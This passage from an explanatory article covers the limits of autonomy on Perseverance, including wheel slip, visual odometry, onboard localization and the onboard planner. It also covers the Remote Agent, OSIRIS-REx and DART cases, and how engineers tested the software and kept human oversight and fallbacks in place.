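A higher tilt limit doesn't tell the software whether the wheels will grip. On Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that Perseverance climbed in September and October 2024, the ground looked like soil that it and Curiosity had crossed before. It turned out to be much looser, and many drives stopped early because the wheels slipped too much. Slip is the share of wheel movement that produces no progress:

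slip = 1 − (distance moved/distance the wheels turned)

The team raised the permitted slip to above 50 percent and drove the rover backwards and across the slope. Planners noticed rocks showing through the sand on the north side of the hill and steered towards that firmer ground, and the rover reached the top. At Midtoya, another sandy slope of around 20 degrees, slip exceeded 94 percent, meaning that the rover moved less than 6 metres for every 100 metres of wheel movement. The science team gave up on the bedrock it had wanted to study.

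Partly buried rocks can also mislead the software, because a height map records only the exposed part. On sols 896 and 897, Perseverance's wheels jammed while steering against rocks with only a small part above the surface. The team compared them to icebergs because most of each rock was underground, which held it firmly in place.

*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that a map of terrain shape leaves out soil strength and wheel slip. It proposes keeping the existing map and adding a learned estimate of how easily the rover can cross a patch of ground. That estimate would have to come from the ground's appearance or from past drives, and experienced planners had misjudged Summerland Trail using both.

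### When visual odometry fails

A rover can't rely on counting wheel turns to measure how far it has driven, because its wheels can slip. Visual odometry tracks features such as pebbles between images taken before and after a short move, and uses them to calculate how far the cameras moved. Comparing this distance with the wheel movement shows how much the wheels slipped. Perseverance has used visual odometry on more than 99 percent of its drive distance.

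Visual odometry needs features to track. In late November and early December 2024, on the way up Lookout Hill, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground with so few features that visual odometry failed 34 times over three drives. Repeated failures trigger a protection rule that ends the drive, because the rover can no longer measure whether it is making progress. The first two drives stopped early, the second after 50 metres and 21 failures.

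Visual odometry had otherwise been very reliable, with a success rate of 99.83 percent over the whole mission. The 34 failures were 42 percent of all failures up to sol 1710, which implies a total of about 81, or an average of roughly one every 520 metres over 42.3 kilometres. But failures cluster, because the next few metres of ground usually look much like the last few, so a high average success rate is a poor guide to the risk on a particular stretch.

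For the third drive, on sol 1347, planners replaced the standard protection with a check that required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They chose this distance because, according to the mechanical design specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The ground had also been firm, so the wheels were unlikely to dig in. Failures continued for the first 26 metres, but visual odometry recovered when the rover reached ground with more visible features.

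This setting was a reasonable risk on firm ground but would have been much more dangerous in the loose soil of Summerland Trail. The rover's software could not distinguish between the two, so people took responsibility for doing so. They kept the automatic stop but widened its limit.

### Finding the rover's position on an orbital map

Even when it works, visual odometry measures only the movement since the last image. Each measurement has a small error, and the errors add up over a drive. The rover's estimate of its position relative to the keep-out zones, which planners drew on an orbital map, becomes less certain. To stay safe, the rover has to treat every zone as larger than planners drew it.

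Suppose the position error starts at zero and grows to kL after L metres of driving. The rover is w metres wide and has to pass between two keep-out zones with a gap of W metres. It can fit only while

W − 2kL ≥ w, which means L ≤ (W − w)/2k

With an assumed error of 2 percent of the distance driven, a rover 3 metres wide could pass through a 15-metre gap only if it reached the gap within 300 metres. Beyond that, the enlarged zones close the gap and the software finds no path, even if the ground is safe. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* describes a real case from sol 385, when growing uncertainty prevented a long drive through a narrow corridor.

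Until 2026, Perseverance needed a person to work out its position. The rover took a panorama, sent it to Earth and waited while someone matched it by hand to an orbital map. Its longest drive without such help was 699.9 metres over three days.

Global localization lets the rover do this matching on board. The rover takes five pairs of stereo images around itself and transforms them into a view from above. The Censible algorithm then finds the place on a stored orbital map that best matches this view. The process takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres. Once the rover has corrected its position, the distance L in the formula above starts again from close to zero, the enlarged keep-out zones shrink, and the rover can drive on without waiting for Earth.

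The calculation would take hours on Perseverance's main computer. It runs instead on a commercial Snapdragon processor that is more than 20 times as fast. The rover carried this processor to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter, which stopped flying in 2024, leaving the processor free. But the processor is not hardened against radiation, and its memory lacks the error correction that many computers use.

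The memory had begun to fail. Engineers first noticed differences of less than a millimetre between runs that should have given identical results. In tests, they found at least 46 "weak bits" in 2 gigabytes of memory, cells that could change from 1 to 0 within seconds and did so more often when warm. The team wrote software that keeps the program out of memory containing known weak bits. To guard against new ones, the rover runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres.

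The first full use was on 2 February 2026, sol 1762, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave the same valid position, and the rover adopted it. A second use two weeks later needed only two runs.

Two matching results are good evidence that a random memory error hasn't corrupted the answer. They are weaker evidence that the position is right, because both runs use the same images, map and algorithm, and could match the view to the same wrong place. This mistake would be worse than an uncertain position, because the rover would treat the wrong position as accurate and place the keep-out zones on the wrong ground. The successful runs in February are encouraging, but two uses are too few to show how often this mistake might happen.

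The developers write that the method allows "potentially unlimited drive distances" without position fixes from Earth. But the rover needs an orbital map of the area, and the first one uploaded covered only a small part of the region it was exploring. Daylight and energy also limit each drive. According to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*, the team next wants to solve the problem of sun glare in the cameras so that the rover can drive for more of the day.

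## Commanding by goals instead of timed sequences

A goal-level command specifies a goal and its constraints, and onboard software works out the timing or steps. A waypoint works similarly on a small scale, because people choose the location and AutoNav finds the path. The same approach can cover a rover's whole day, including its photographs, drives, heating and sleep.

A command in a timed sequence pairs an action with a start time. A goal-level command has more parts, which can be written as

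(a, e, l, d, R, p)

Here a is the action, e and l are the earliest and latest permitted start times, d is the expected duration, and p is the priority. R is a list of conditions, such as a warm motor, a minimum battery charge or the success of an earlier activity. Onboard software has to find a start time between e and l at which all the conditions in R are met. If there is none, the action doesn't take place.

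The table shows an invented morning's work for a rover, written both ways.

| Work | Timed sequence | Goal-level commands |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph a layered rock | Start at 10:00 | Start between 10:00 and 10:45; allow 30 minutes; camera mast must be warm |
| Drive to a waypoint | Start at 10:30, stop by 12:00 | Start between 10:15 and 11:15, after the rock photographs; allow 90 minutes; wheel motors must be warm |
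| Photograph the new surroundings | Heat the mast from 11:50, start at 12:00 | Start by 13:00, after the drive; allow 30 minutes; mast must be warm |
| Film the sky | Left out, because the energy forecast is too tight | Optional; start between 11:00 and 13:00; allow 10 minutes; only if enough charge will remain |
| Sleep | Start at 12:30 | No command; the software finds the time |

Timed sequences waste time because nobody can predict exactly how long work on Mars will take. Planners therefore allow generous durations, and a rover that finishes early stays awake until the next fixed start time. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of several Curiosity campaigns in which blocks of commands finished more than 20 percent early on average. With shorter allowances, more activities would run over. An overrun can cancel the next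 activity and everything that depends on it, and the ground team then has to work out where the plan failed. Planners set the durations so that such failures happened in fewer than one plan in a hundred.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let software called the Remote Agent plan and run part of the Deep Space 1 mission from goals. NASA had launched the probe the year before to test new technology.

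The idea grew out of work on Cassini, a spacecraft that had to fire its engine at the right moment to enter orbit around Saturn. If the engine failed during the burn, help from Earth would come too late. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how Cassini's engineers wrote one special sequence, along with software that could switch to the backup engine, recalculate the remaining burn and restart the sequence. This solution applied only to that event on Cassini. The Remote Agent's designers wanted software that could write a new sequence after a failure. In October 1995, their prototype completed a simulated Saturn manoeuvre despite many failures, some caused by unintended errors in the simulator.

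The planner, one of the Remote Agent's three components, broke goals down into activities and arranged them on timelines, one for each independent part of the spacecraft. Constraints linked the timelines. For example, the spacecraft had to hold its aim at the target while taking a picture. The planner gave most activities a range of start and end times, so a small delay didn't invalidate the plan.

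The executive carried out the plan by turning each activity into detailed commands. It started the next activity once the previous one had finished and all other conditions were met. If one method failed, it could try another.

The third part diagnosed faults from a model of the hardware, instead of using a fixed rule for each fault. It compared the commands sent with the readings that came back and looked for the most likely state of the spacecraft:

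the state s with the highest P(s | commands, readings)

Suppose a sensor reports that a device is off just after a command to turn it on. Either the switch has stuck, with an assumed probability of 1 in 1,000, or the sensor has failed, with a probability of 1 in 100. On this evidence alone, a failed sensor is ten times as likely. If the device is also sending data, it must be on, which rules out a stuck switch. The software could then suggest a repair that wouldn't disturb other work. When no repair succeeded, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft in a stable standby mode and requested a new plan from the planner.

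Pell and colleagues added ways to command some parts of the spacecraft by goals and others by timed commands, even simultaneously, so operators didn't have to hand over everything at once. Operators could also correct the software's information about the hardware, for instance by marking a sensor as faulty.

The Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. It planned its own activities, ran the ion engine and pointed the camera at asteroids to determine the spacecraft's position. Engineers tested it with false readings that imitated faults. In the first test, the camera's power switch seemed to be stuck on, and the planner produced a new plan that allowed for it.

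On 18 May, the ion engine kept running when it should have shut down. The executive consisted of several threads, parts of a program that run side by side and signal one another when they finish a step. Before a thread began to wait for a signal, it checked whether the signal had already come. This time the signal came in the brief interval between the check and the start of the wait. The thread missed it and kept waiting, while another thread waited for the first. Neither could continue, so the command to stop the engine never went out. Engineers noticed the problem and halted the experiment from the ground.

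This error was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two events happened first. It had not appeared in ground tests because the events had always happened in a harmless order. If an error occurs in one run out of 1,000, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 test runs will miss it.

The team found the cause within hours and judged a repeat so unlikely that it flew the same software again. In a shorter run on 21 May, the Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and, when a thruster stuck shut, switched to a control mode that didn't need it. Its two periods of control totalled about 48 hours, according to Gaines and colleagues.

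The experiment showed that the three parts could work together in flight, but two days of testing with a few faults chosen by the engineers is weak evidence of long-term reliability. The error also showed a drawback of flexible execution. The plan was sound, but the program that carried it out had a flaw and relied on a signal between threads to stop the engine. A command to stop the engine at a fixed minute would not have needed that signal.

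### How Perseverance's planner builds a schedule

Rover missions were slow to adopt onboard planning, although Earth Observing-1 used the CASPER planner for over a dozen years. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) records that engineers proposed both CASPER and the AEGIS targeting software for Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, but the mission approved only AEGIS. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler but left it out. Work on Perseverance's planner began in 2016, and the mission has used it regularly since 5 October 2023.

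The ground team sends up a plan file with a list of activities. Some are mandatory and some are optional. Each comes with permitted start times, a priority and any dependencies on other activities. The team also sets limits for the whole plan, including the lowest battery charge allowed and the charge that must remain at handover, when the next plan takes over. The planner then considers the activities in order of priority:

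1. It takes the next activity and finds the start times that its window allows.
2. It removes times that would break a dependency or require more of a resource than is available, such as peak power.
3. It adds any heating the activity needs.
4. It works out when the rover would have to be awake and forecasts the battery charge.
5. If everything fits, it places the activity in the schedule. Otherwise it leaves the activity out and moves on to the next.

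*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes heating as the most complicated part of planning. Motors and some instruments have to reach a safe temperature before use and stay warm while they work. Preheating takes longer and uses more energy on a cold morning, so the energy an activity needs depends on when it starts. Two activities that use the same heaters can share one preheating period if they are close together in time. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner divides the day into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes and treats the temperature as constant within each one.

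Sleep is just as important, because the rover uses more power when awake than its plutonium source supplies. It therefore takes naps during the day. If B(0) is the battery's present charge, the forecast for a later time t is

B(t) = B(0) + energy supplied − energy used

The forecast has to stay above the minimum throughout the plan and above the handover level at the end.

While the rover works, the software compares the schedule with what happens. A separate program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and handles small differences without a new schedule. If the rover is idle, the controller can start a later activity early. If an activity isn't ready to start, the controller can delay it, and cancels it if the delay becomes too long. The controller also monitors temperatures, so heating can start later on a warm day.

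A larger difference triggers a full rescheduling. According to Chien, this happens when a plan starts, at a wakeup, when a timer goes off, when an activity fails or the software cancels it, and when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. By September 2025, the planner had run 10,688 scheduling cycles in 656 sols, about 16 per sol.

### A drive that ends 20 minutes early

The invented morning in the table above shows how rescheduling can help. Suppose the rover starts driving at 10:30 and reaches its waypoint at 11:40 instead of 12:00. Warming the camera mast takes 10 minutes. Under the original schedule, the battery was forecast to finish 10 watt-hours above the handover level.

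Assume that the power source supplies 100 watts, and that the rover uses 150 watts when awake and 40 when asleep. Each extra minute awake then costs 110 watt-minutes of charge compared with sleeping. In the original schedule, the sky film could only have run from 12:30 to 12:40, after the photographs of the surroundings. Ten more minutes awake would have cost

110 × 10/60 = 18.3 watt-hours

Adding an assumed 5 watt-hours for the camera gives 23.3, more than the 10 available, so the planner had left the film out.

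When the drive ends early, the planner runs again. It starts with the photographs of the surroundings because they are mandatory. The mast is too cold for them to begin at 11:40, so the planner schedules heating immediately and the photographs from 11:50 to 12:20. It then tries the film at 12:20. The rover would still go to sleep at 12:30, as in the original schedule, so the film now uses only the camera's 5 watt-hours. The forecast remains 5 watt-hours above the handover level, so the planner adds the film to the schedule.

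| Time | With the timed sequence | With the onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | Drive ends; rover waits | Drive ends; mast heating starts |
| 11:50 | Mast heating starts | Photographs start |
| 12:00 | Photographs start | Photographs continue |
| 12:20 | Photographs continue | Photographs end; film starts |
| 12:30 | Photographs end; rover sleeps | Film ends; rover sleeps |

The drive finished 20 minutes early, but the photographs were taken only 10 minutes early because heating took up the other 10 minutes. For simplicity, the calculation also ignores the energy saved by running the wheel motors for less time.

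Without the film, the rover could have gone to sleep at 12:20 and saved 18.3 watt-hours for the next sol. Sleeping is a good use of spare time if the battery has room for the energy saved. Once the battery is full, the rover can benefit from extra energy only by using it on the same sol.

Gaines and colleagues describe two other ways to use spare time. An expanding activity continues until it reaches a time or energy limit. If the drive had been an expanding activity with a more distant goal, the rover could have kept going for the remaining 20 minutes and gained about 31 metres at its average hazard-avoidance speed of 93 metres per hour. A switch group gives the planner a few versions of one activity, and the planner can choose a more demanding version if resources allow.

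Flexible timing can also cause trouble. If photographs before a drive run long, the planner may push the drive back until it misses its latest start time. A cutoff for the photographs can prevent this. When an activity that needs heating has less than 15 minutes of leeway, a slightly colder morning than forecast can also delay it past its window, and the rover then drops it. Chien describes a fix in which the ground software adds a small helper activity 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover wakes up and starts heating in time, though this uses extra energy.

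### Why the planner doesn't backtrack

Once the planner has placed an activity, it doesn't move or delete that activity to make room for another during the same scheduling cycle. This is a greedy algorithm without backtracking, so it can miss a schedule that would fit every activity.

Suppose activities A and B each take an hour, and the rover can do only one at a time. A can start at any time from 10:00 to 11:00, but B has to start at 10:00. If A has the higher priority, the planner puts it at 10:00, and B no longer fits. A planner that could backtrack would move A to 11:00 and schedule both.

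Accepting such losses saves computing time. With 10 activities and 20 possible start times for each, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, about 10 trillion. A planner that places one activity at a time examines at most 200 start times. Backtracking planners don't usually try every combination, but in difficult cases they may have to try a great many, and their running time is hard to predict.

On Perseverance, a long planning run could hold up a drive because the planner has priority over the navigation software. The planner runs on the slow RAD750 processor, which it shares with about 90 other software tasks. In the first year, a scheduling cycle took six seconds on average. The planner limits how many activities it considers at once. The rest wait in a queue called the hopper and join as earlier ones finish.

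People can avoid many of the missed schedules by preparing the plan well. In the example, they could give B the higher priority or stop A from starting before 11:00. This is harder for a full day, because activities may finish early, finish late or fail in many combinations, and each combination changes what is left to schedule. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype that simulates many days with random variations and uses the results to set priorities.

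The simple method also makes the rover's behaviour easier to predict. Hazelrig and colleagues tell operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its window permits, even when a later start would save energy. This could surprise experienced operators who expected the rover to minimise its heating or time awake. The team therefore added a ground tool that narrows the windows to save energy before the plan is sent to the rover.

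### What the planner has achieved

By 25 September 2025, the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols. Perseverance had carried out 11,864 requested activities under the planner's control, including driving 17.4 kilometres and collecting eight rock cores. By December 2025, the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 sols, according to Chien.

These totals show heavy use but don't measure the planner's benefit, because the rover would also have driven and drilled with timed sequences. The extra work that was possible only because of the planner is more direct evidence. According to Gaines, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in the first year, and up to 75 metres in a single drive.

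Chien reports an informal analysis of the planner's optional activities over more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319. Of these activities, 96 percent ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities the team had requested directly. The team had therefore offered only about eight optional activities for every hundred it requested directly, and it might have been able to offer more, since so few failed to run.

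Hazelrig and colleagues explain that so many optional activities fit because the ground team's power model still assumes a good deal of idle time, which makes its forecasts pessimistic. Optional activities don't count against that model, and they often run even when it predicts too little energy. Part of the 7.7 percent therefore comes from letting the rover rely on its actual battery charge instead of a cautious forecast. The gain is real, but a count of activities doesn't measure their scientific value, since a ten-minute film counts as much as a long measurement of a rare mineral.

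Chien considers it more valuable that the rover can finish a plan with more charge left. The team can then avoid spending a sol on recharging, and a series of tasks that takes many sols moves faster. The planner has also improved some measurements. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best at a particular temperature, and timed operations often heated it too much because forecasts were cautious. The planner can start heating later if the day is warm, or take the measurement earlier if heating finishes early.

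In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a larger figure, from a paper that found the planner raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 percent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 7.7 percent, which leaves out savings such as avoided recharging sols. But its meaning depends on the definition of productivity and the baseline. A comparison of sols before and after October 2023 would also reflect changes in terrain, scientific aims and the team's experience. For example, the ground team became faster over the same period, and by March 2025 it needed less than six hours on average to prepare a one-sol plan.

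A fairer comparison would replay the same plans in a simulator with the activity durations and temperatures that the rover experienced. One run would use the planner and the other would use fixed start times. The simulator would need to model heating and battery charge accurately, which is difficult. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the mission uses three power models and still hasn't reconciled them.

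Most of the detailed evidence comes from the planner's own developers, who know the system best but also have a stake in its success. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), who have all worked on the project, report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. The mission's continued use of the planner is harder to dismiss, because the operators could have gone back to timed sequences. By March 2025, they had done so only for exceptional work such as software updates and recovery from safe mode.

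They also use the planner for demanding tasks. Perseverance took its first sample under the planner's control a week after the changeover, although some people had thought during development that collecting samples would be too complex and risky for the planner.

Gaines counts five anomaly reports from the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. In two of these cases, the rover lost an activity. One activity was left out of the schedule, partly because of the software. In the other case, the software rejected the plan file after the team activated a plan in an unusual way. None of the problems kept the team from using the planner for the next plan. Still, Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar failures can reduce operators' confidence more than an ordinary command error, because their causes are harder to find.

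### What the planner is free to choose

Perseverance's planner has less freedom than the word "goal" can suggest. People have already worked out each activity in its plan file in detail, and the planner carries it out by starting command sequences written on Earth, as in traditional operations. The planner chooses when the activity happens and, if resources are short, whether it happens.

The planner also adds activities. During the first year, the rover executed more than 22,000 activities, of which people had requested about 7,000. The rest supported the requested work, mainly by heating hardware or by waking the rover and putting it to sleep. The planner can't add a photograph or measurement that isn't in the plan file, and it can't move a communication window to make room for more science.

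Hazelrig and colleagues also don't let the ground team write plans in which a sol could have entirely different outcomes, so a team that planned a drive won't find the next day that the rover drilled a rock instead. One reason is the time people would need to prepare every branch in advance. A member of the working group that designed the operations said of the human role, "Have to have someone to put intent into the system."

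The Remote Agent had more freedom, because its planner could break a goal down into steps and choose among them, but it could only use types of activity that engineers had described in its models. Earth Observing-1's software had a different kind of freedom, since it could request a new observation based on what it detected in an image. Perseverance's planner doesn't analyse images, so an activity to take a photograph can succeed even if the picture is too blurred to use. Strictly speaking, "photograph this rock between 10:00 and 10:45" is a goal-level command, but its goal is to run the camera sequence rather than to obtain a clear picture.

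The rock core Sapphire Canyon shows how people and the planner divide the work. Perseverance drilled it in July 2024 from a rock called Cheyava Falls, and it contains possible signs of ancient microbial life. Scientists chose the rock and decided to drill it, and the planner scheduled the drilling along with the heating and sleep around it. Chien lists the core among the discoveries made under the planner's control because the drilling was part of a three-sol plan the planner ran.

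## Testing, limits and fallbacks

The same plan file can lead Perseverance's planner to different schedules, depending on how long a drive takes or how cold the morning is. Engineers therefore had to show that the planner follows its rules in likely situations, and that the rover stays safe if the planner breaks them. Checking one expected timetable, as they do for a timed sequence, wasn't enough. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) is the main account of this work.

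### Proving that the scheduler finishes

A scheduling cycle that never ended would leave the rover without an up-to-date schedule. The developers ruled this out by showing that each part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work for an input of limited size, so the whole calculation has to finish (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*).

Heating was an obstacle. Preheating has to end at the time t when an activity starts, but its duration h varies with its own start time s. The software has to find an s for which

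s + h(s) = t

An early design used a root-finding algorithm, which improves a guess step by step and may never reach an answer. The developers replaced it with an inverted table of heating times, so the software can look up the start time directly.

The same analysis gave a formula for how much computing the scheduler needs. For a fixed number of heating periods, the formula's fastest-growing term rises with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities multiplies the work by at most eight. The developers aimed to keep each cycle under about 30 seconds, and they limited how often the scheduler can run so that other programs have enough computing time.

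The proof guarantees that the scheduler finishes, but the schedule may still be poor. It also doesn't cover the separate program that starts and stops activities, where the Remote Agent's timing error occurred in 1999.

The developers left out some features because verifying them would have taken too much work. One was a model that predicted how long the next scheduling cycle would take. The planner can't place new activities in the period immediately ahead, because that time may pass while it is still calculating. With a good prediction, it could have shortened this period for quick cycles. The team built the model but decided the gain didn't justify the extra software and testing, so the rover uses a fixed period.

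### Choosing a finite set of tests

Every rescheduling cycle is a point where the day can take a different course. If each of n cycles can turn out in b ways, the number of possible days is

bⁿ

If each planning cycle had only two possible outcomes, a sol with the average 16 cycles could unfold in 65,536 ways. On the busiest sol up to early 2025, the planner ran 55 times, which would allow about 36 quadrillion.

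Engineers couldn't test every way a day could unfold, so they concentrated on the rules that determine what happens. For the first release, they checked 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests, each covering a function such as heating, sleep or the dependencies between activities. By February 2025, they had completed 182 test cases in 35 groups.

One set of tests used a chain of activities, A to D, in which C couldn't run because nobody had sent its command sequence to the rover. The planner has to drop D if D requires C to have finished, but D should still run if it requires C to have "finished or not been scheduled". The engineers tested both cases because the driving team planned to use the second kind of dependency, so that one dropped activity wouldn't make the planner drop all the later ones.

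Tests of single functions can miss faults that appear only when functions interact. The team therefore also converted real plans from sols 100 to 600, which the rover had carried out as timed sequences, and ran them in simulation with the planner in control. Earth Observing-1's engineers had relied mainly on whole scenarios, but Reich and Chien consider this insufficient for a rover, whose surroundings and activities are harder to predict.

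Testing with real plans also took the place of a formal campaign of randomly varied simulations. Reich and Chien think such a campaign would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Real plans are good evidence about ordinary days, but people wrote them for timed sequences, so they are less likely to include the unusual combinations that a flexible schedule can create.

The number of successful tests can't be turned into a failure rate. Even if 182 randomly chosen plans had all succeeded, the true failure rate q could still be as high as 1.6 percent, because

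(1 − q)¹⁸² = 0.05

when q is 0.016. At that rate, a run of 182 successes would still happen one time in 20. The actual tests were more useful than random ones for finding faults, because engineers designed them to provoke situations that might take years to occur by chance. For the same reason, they don't show how often the planner fails in normal use.

Restricting operations also reduced the number of cases. Hazelrig and colleagues give the example of a promise not to drive blind at midnight, which greatly simplifies heating the wheel motors. The first release of the planner also had to keep activities in their original order, which for six activities leaves only one of 720 possible orders.

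Most tests ran on simulators. A few ran on the same type of computer used in flight or on JPL's test rover, a near-copy of Perseverance on Earth. While testing the first release, the team found and resolved 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved heating. The developers corrected the software for some anomalies, and operators received new rules to avoid others.

By February 2025, 59 problems had been found in testing and six in flight. Testing had therefore caught about nine in ten of the known problems, but the number still undiscovered is unknown.

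### From a half-hour trial to daily use

After the simulations, the team handed over control on Mars in steps. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, describes three trials on Perseverance between May and July 2023:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about half an hour, using dummy activities that moved no hardware. It started activities early and late, and aborted ones that ran too long.
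2. It worked around communication windows, put the rover to sleep, woke it and managed heating, still with dummy activities.
3. It controlled the rover for a whole sol of real engineering and science work.

These trials checked whether results from the simulators also held on the real rover. A readiness test from 2 to 14 August then checked whether people could work with the planner. The operations team wrote plans with its normal staff, tools and deadlines, the test rover carried them out, and the team used the results to write the next plan. The team fully met every objective of the test except one, heating that continued during the handover between plans, which was a partial success.

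More than 150 staff took part in training before the planner entered regular use in October. The training consisted of seven sessions with over ten hours of material. For about the first six months, a specialist called the OBP Chair, who understood the planner's behaviour, also helped the others prepare and interpret plans.

The first release could shorten, lengthen or shift activities but not reorder them. A second release allowed reordering and optional activities, and the remaining features the operations team wanted were available by May 2024.

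The old method of timed sequences remained as a fallback, and in August 2023 the staff rehearsed switching to and from it. Apart from the exceptional work mentioned earlier, the mission returned to timed sequences only for the solar conjunction of November 2023. Of the mission's 159 incident reports since October 2023, Waldram connects 25 with the new way of working. Most of those 25 came from problems that people caught on the ground.

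A fallback is useful only if people can still operate it. Keeping two methods means maintaining two sets of procedures and training staff in both, which creates new opportunities for error. The planner's team therefore made sure the new method could handle every kind of work the mission needed, so that operators would not have to keep switching between the two.

### Limits outside the planner

Testing can't rule out every mistake, so Perseverance also has protections that don't depend on the planner being right. According to Gaines, the planner runs on top of the same software layers that protect the rover from human command errors. To put the rover to sleep, for instance, the planner sends a request to the program that also handles sleep commands from Earth. That program checks that the rover won't sleep through a communication window. Separate fault monitors track power, temperature and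 battery charge, and can stop the rover's work whatever the planner has scheduled.

A temperature limit works the same way whether a motor overheats because of a bad schedule, a bad command from Earth or a broken heater switch, so engineers don't have to foresee how the planner might go wrong.

How much a limit reduces the risk depends on its independence. Let e be the probability of a dangerous error and m the probability that the limit fails to catch it. The probability of damage is then

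e × m

If e is 1 in 100 and m is 1 in 1,000, the risk is 1 in 100,000. But if half of the dangerous errors come from bad data that also cause the limit to miss them, m is at least one half and the risk is at least 1 in 200. The planner uses the rover's own estimate of its battery charge, so a monitor that used the same estimate would share any error in it.

### A descent that could abort itself

Stopping and waiting for instructions from Earth is a good response for a rover on level ground, but not for a spacecraft descending towards an asteroid. Engineers have to authorise the spacecraft's retreat in advance.

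On 20 October 2020, NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft descended to the asteroid Bennu to collect a sample. Radio signals took about 18 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not guide the descent in real time. The spacecraft compared its camera images with a stored catalogue of surface features to determine its position and predict where it would touch down. It then checked the predicted spot against an onboard map of hazards. If the spot was unsafe, the spacecraft was programmed to fire its thrusters automatically and back away from a height of about 5 metres.

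The predicted spot was safe. OSIRIS-REx touched the surface within about a metre of its target, collected material for a few seconds and backed away automatically, as planned.

People had decided beforehand what counted as a hazard, when the spacecraft would check for one and what it would do if the check failed. As with a rover that refuses a doubtful path, a needless abort would do less harm than a missed hazard. The team had also rehearsed the approach twice that year, the second time to about 40 metres above the surface. The hazard abort was never triggered, so the descent is better evidence that the check would allow a good approach than that it would stop a bad one.

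### The DART collision

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft hit its target even though it, too, had a collision-avoidance system. It is unrelated to the later DART that struck an asteroid on purpose in 2022. NASA launched the spacecraft in April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without human control. DART had already bumped into MUBLCOM when, about 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission, it used up the propellant available for its manoeuvres and began to retire.

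NASA's mishap investigation, summarised publicly in 2006, traced both problems to navigation. DART's software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed by combining predictions with measurements. When the estimate and the measurements differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from a GPS receiver's readings. But the receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, a known fault for which the team hadn't installed the correction.

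Each restart therefore introduced the error again. Over three minutes, an uncorrected error of 0.6 metres per second amounts to

0.6 × 180 = 108 metres

The estimate soon disagreed with the measurements again, and the software restarted about once every three minutes. DART kept firing its thrusters to correct its course based on wrong information, which used up the propellant.

Prelaunch tests didn't reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. A late, inadequately tested change to the software's settings also made the navigation more sensitive to bad data.

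The collision-avoidance system activated less than a minute and a half before the impact, but it relied on the same faulty estimate of distance and speed, so it couldn't steer DART clear. A video sensor could have measured the distance accurately, but DART narrowly missed the waypoint that would have switched the sensor to that mode. People on the ground couldn't intervene because DART had no means of receiving commands.

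OSIRIS-REx's hazard check wasn't fully independent of its navigation either, since both used the position calculated from camera images. Checking the navigation during rehearsals at Bennu and having a retreat ready protected the spacecraft better. DART's restart rule was meant as a safeguard, but it replaced a doubtful estimate with a reading that the software could not check.

### What operators need before and after

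With a timed sequence, operators can predict one normal course of events and compare the rover's data with it. A planner can produce many normal courses of events. JPL used an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton to study what operators would need in that case.

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues) proposes that operators simulate the plan many times before sending it. The simulations would vary whatever is uncertain, such as how long an activity takes, whether a camera resets, or how many plumes erupt on Triton. Software would group similar outcomes and estimate how likely each group is. If the spacecraft missed an important observation in one group, scientists could change that observation's priority and run the simulations again.

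After the spacecraft has acted, operators need to know what it did and why. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that a planner can hide a deteriorating part by working around it. If a heater gradually needs more power, the planner might drop an optional film each afternoon and still finish all the mandatory work, so a list of completed activities would not reveal the problem. To find it, operators would have to compare the heater's power use with the simulations that most resembled the actual day.

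Explaining a planner's decision also requires data, which take up downlink capacity that could carry science data. The planner may have used far more information than the spacecraft can send. On Perseverance, the software saves a summary of each schedule and the conditions at its start. A tool on Earth can rerun the same scheduling code from those conditions and show each step of the decision. This greatly reduces the amount of data sent, but it works only because the scheduler always produces the same schedule from the same conditions.

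In a trial lasting several days, JPL operators and scientists ran the imaginary Neptune mission using mock-ups of the proposed tools. Castano and colleagues report that the participants could command the spacecraft and interpret its decisions with confidence. That is encouraging, but the people who designed the tools also ran the trial, and mock-ups can't show how well finished software would cope with a real fault. Castano and colleagues also recommended a new role, the autonomy engineer, to explain the software's behaviour to the rest of the team. Perseverance's temporary OBP Chair did much the same job.

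### Whether verification costs too much

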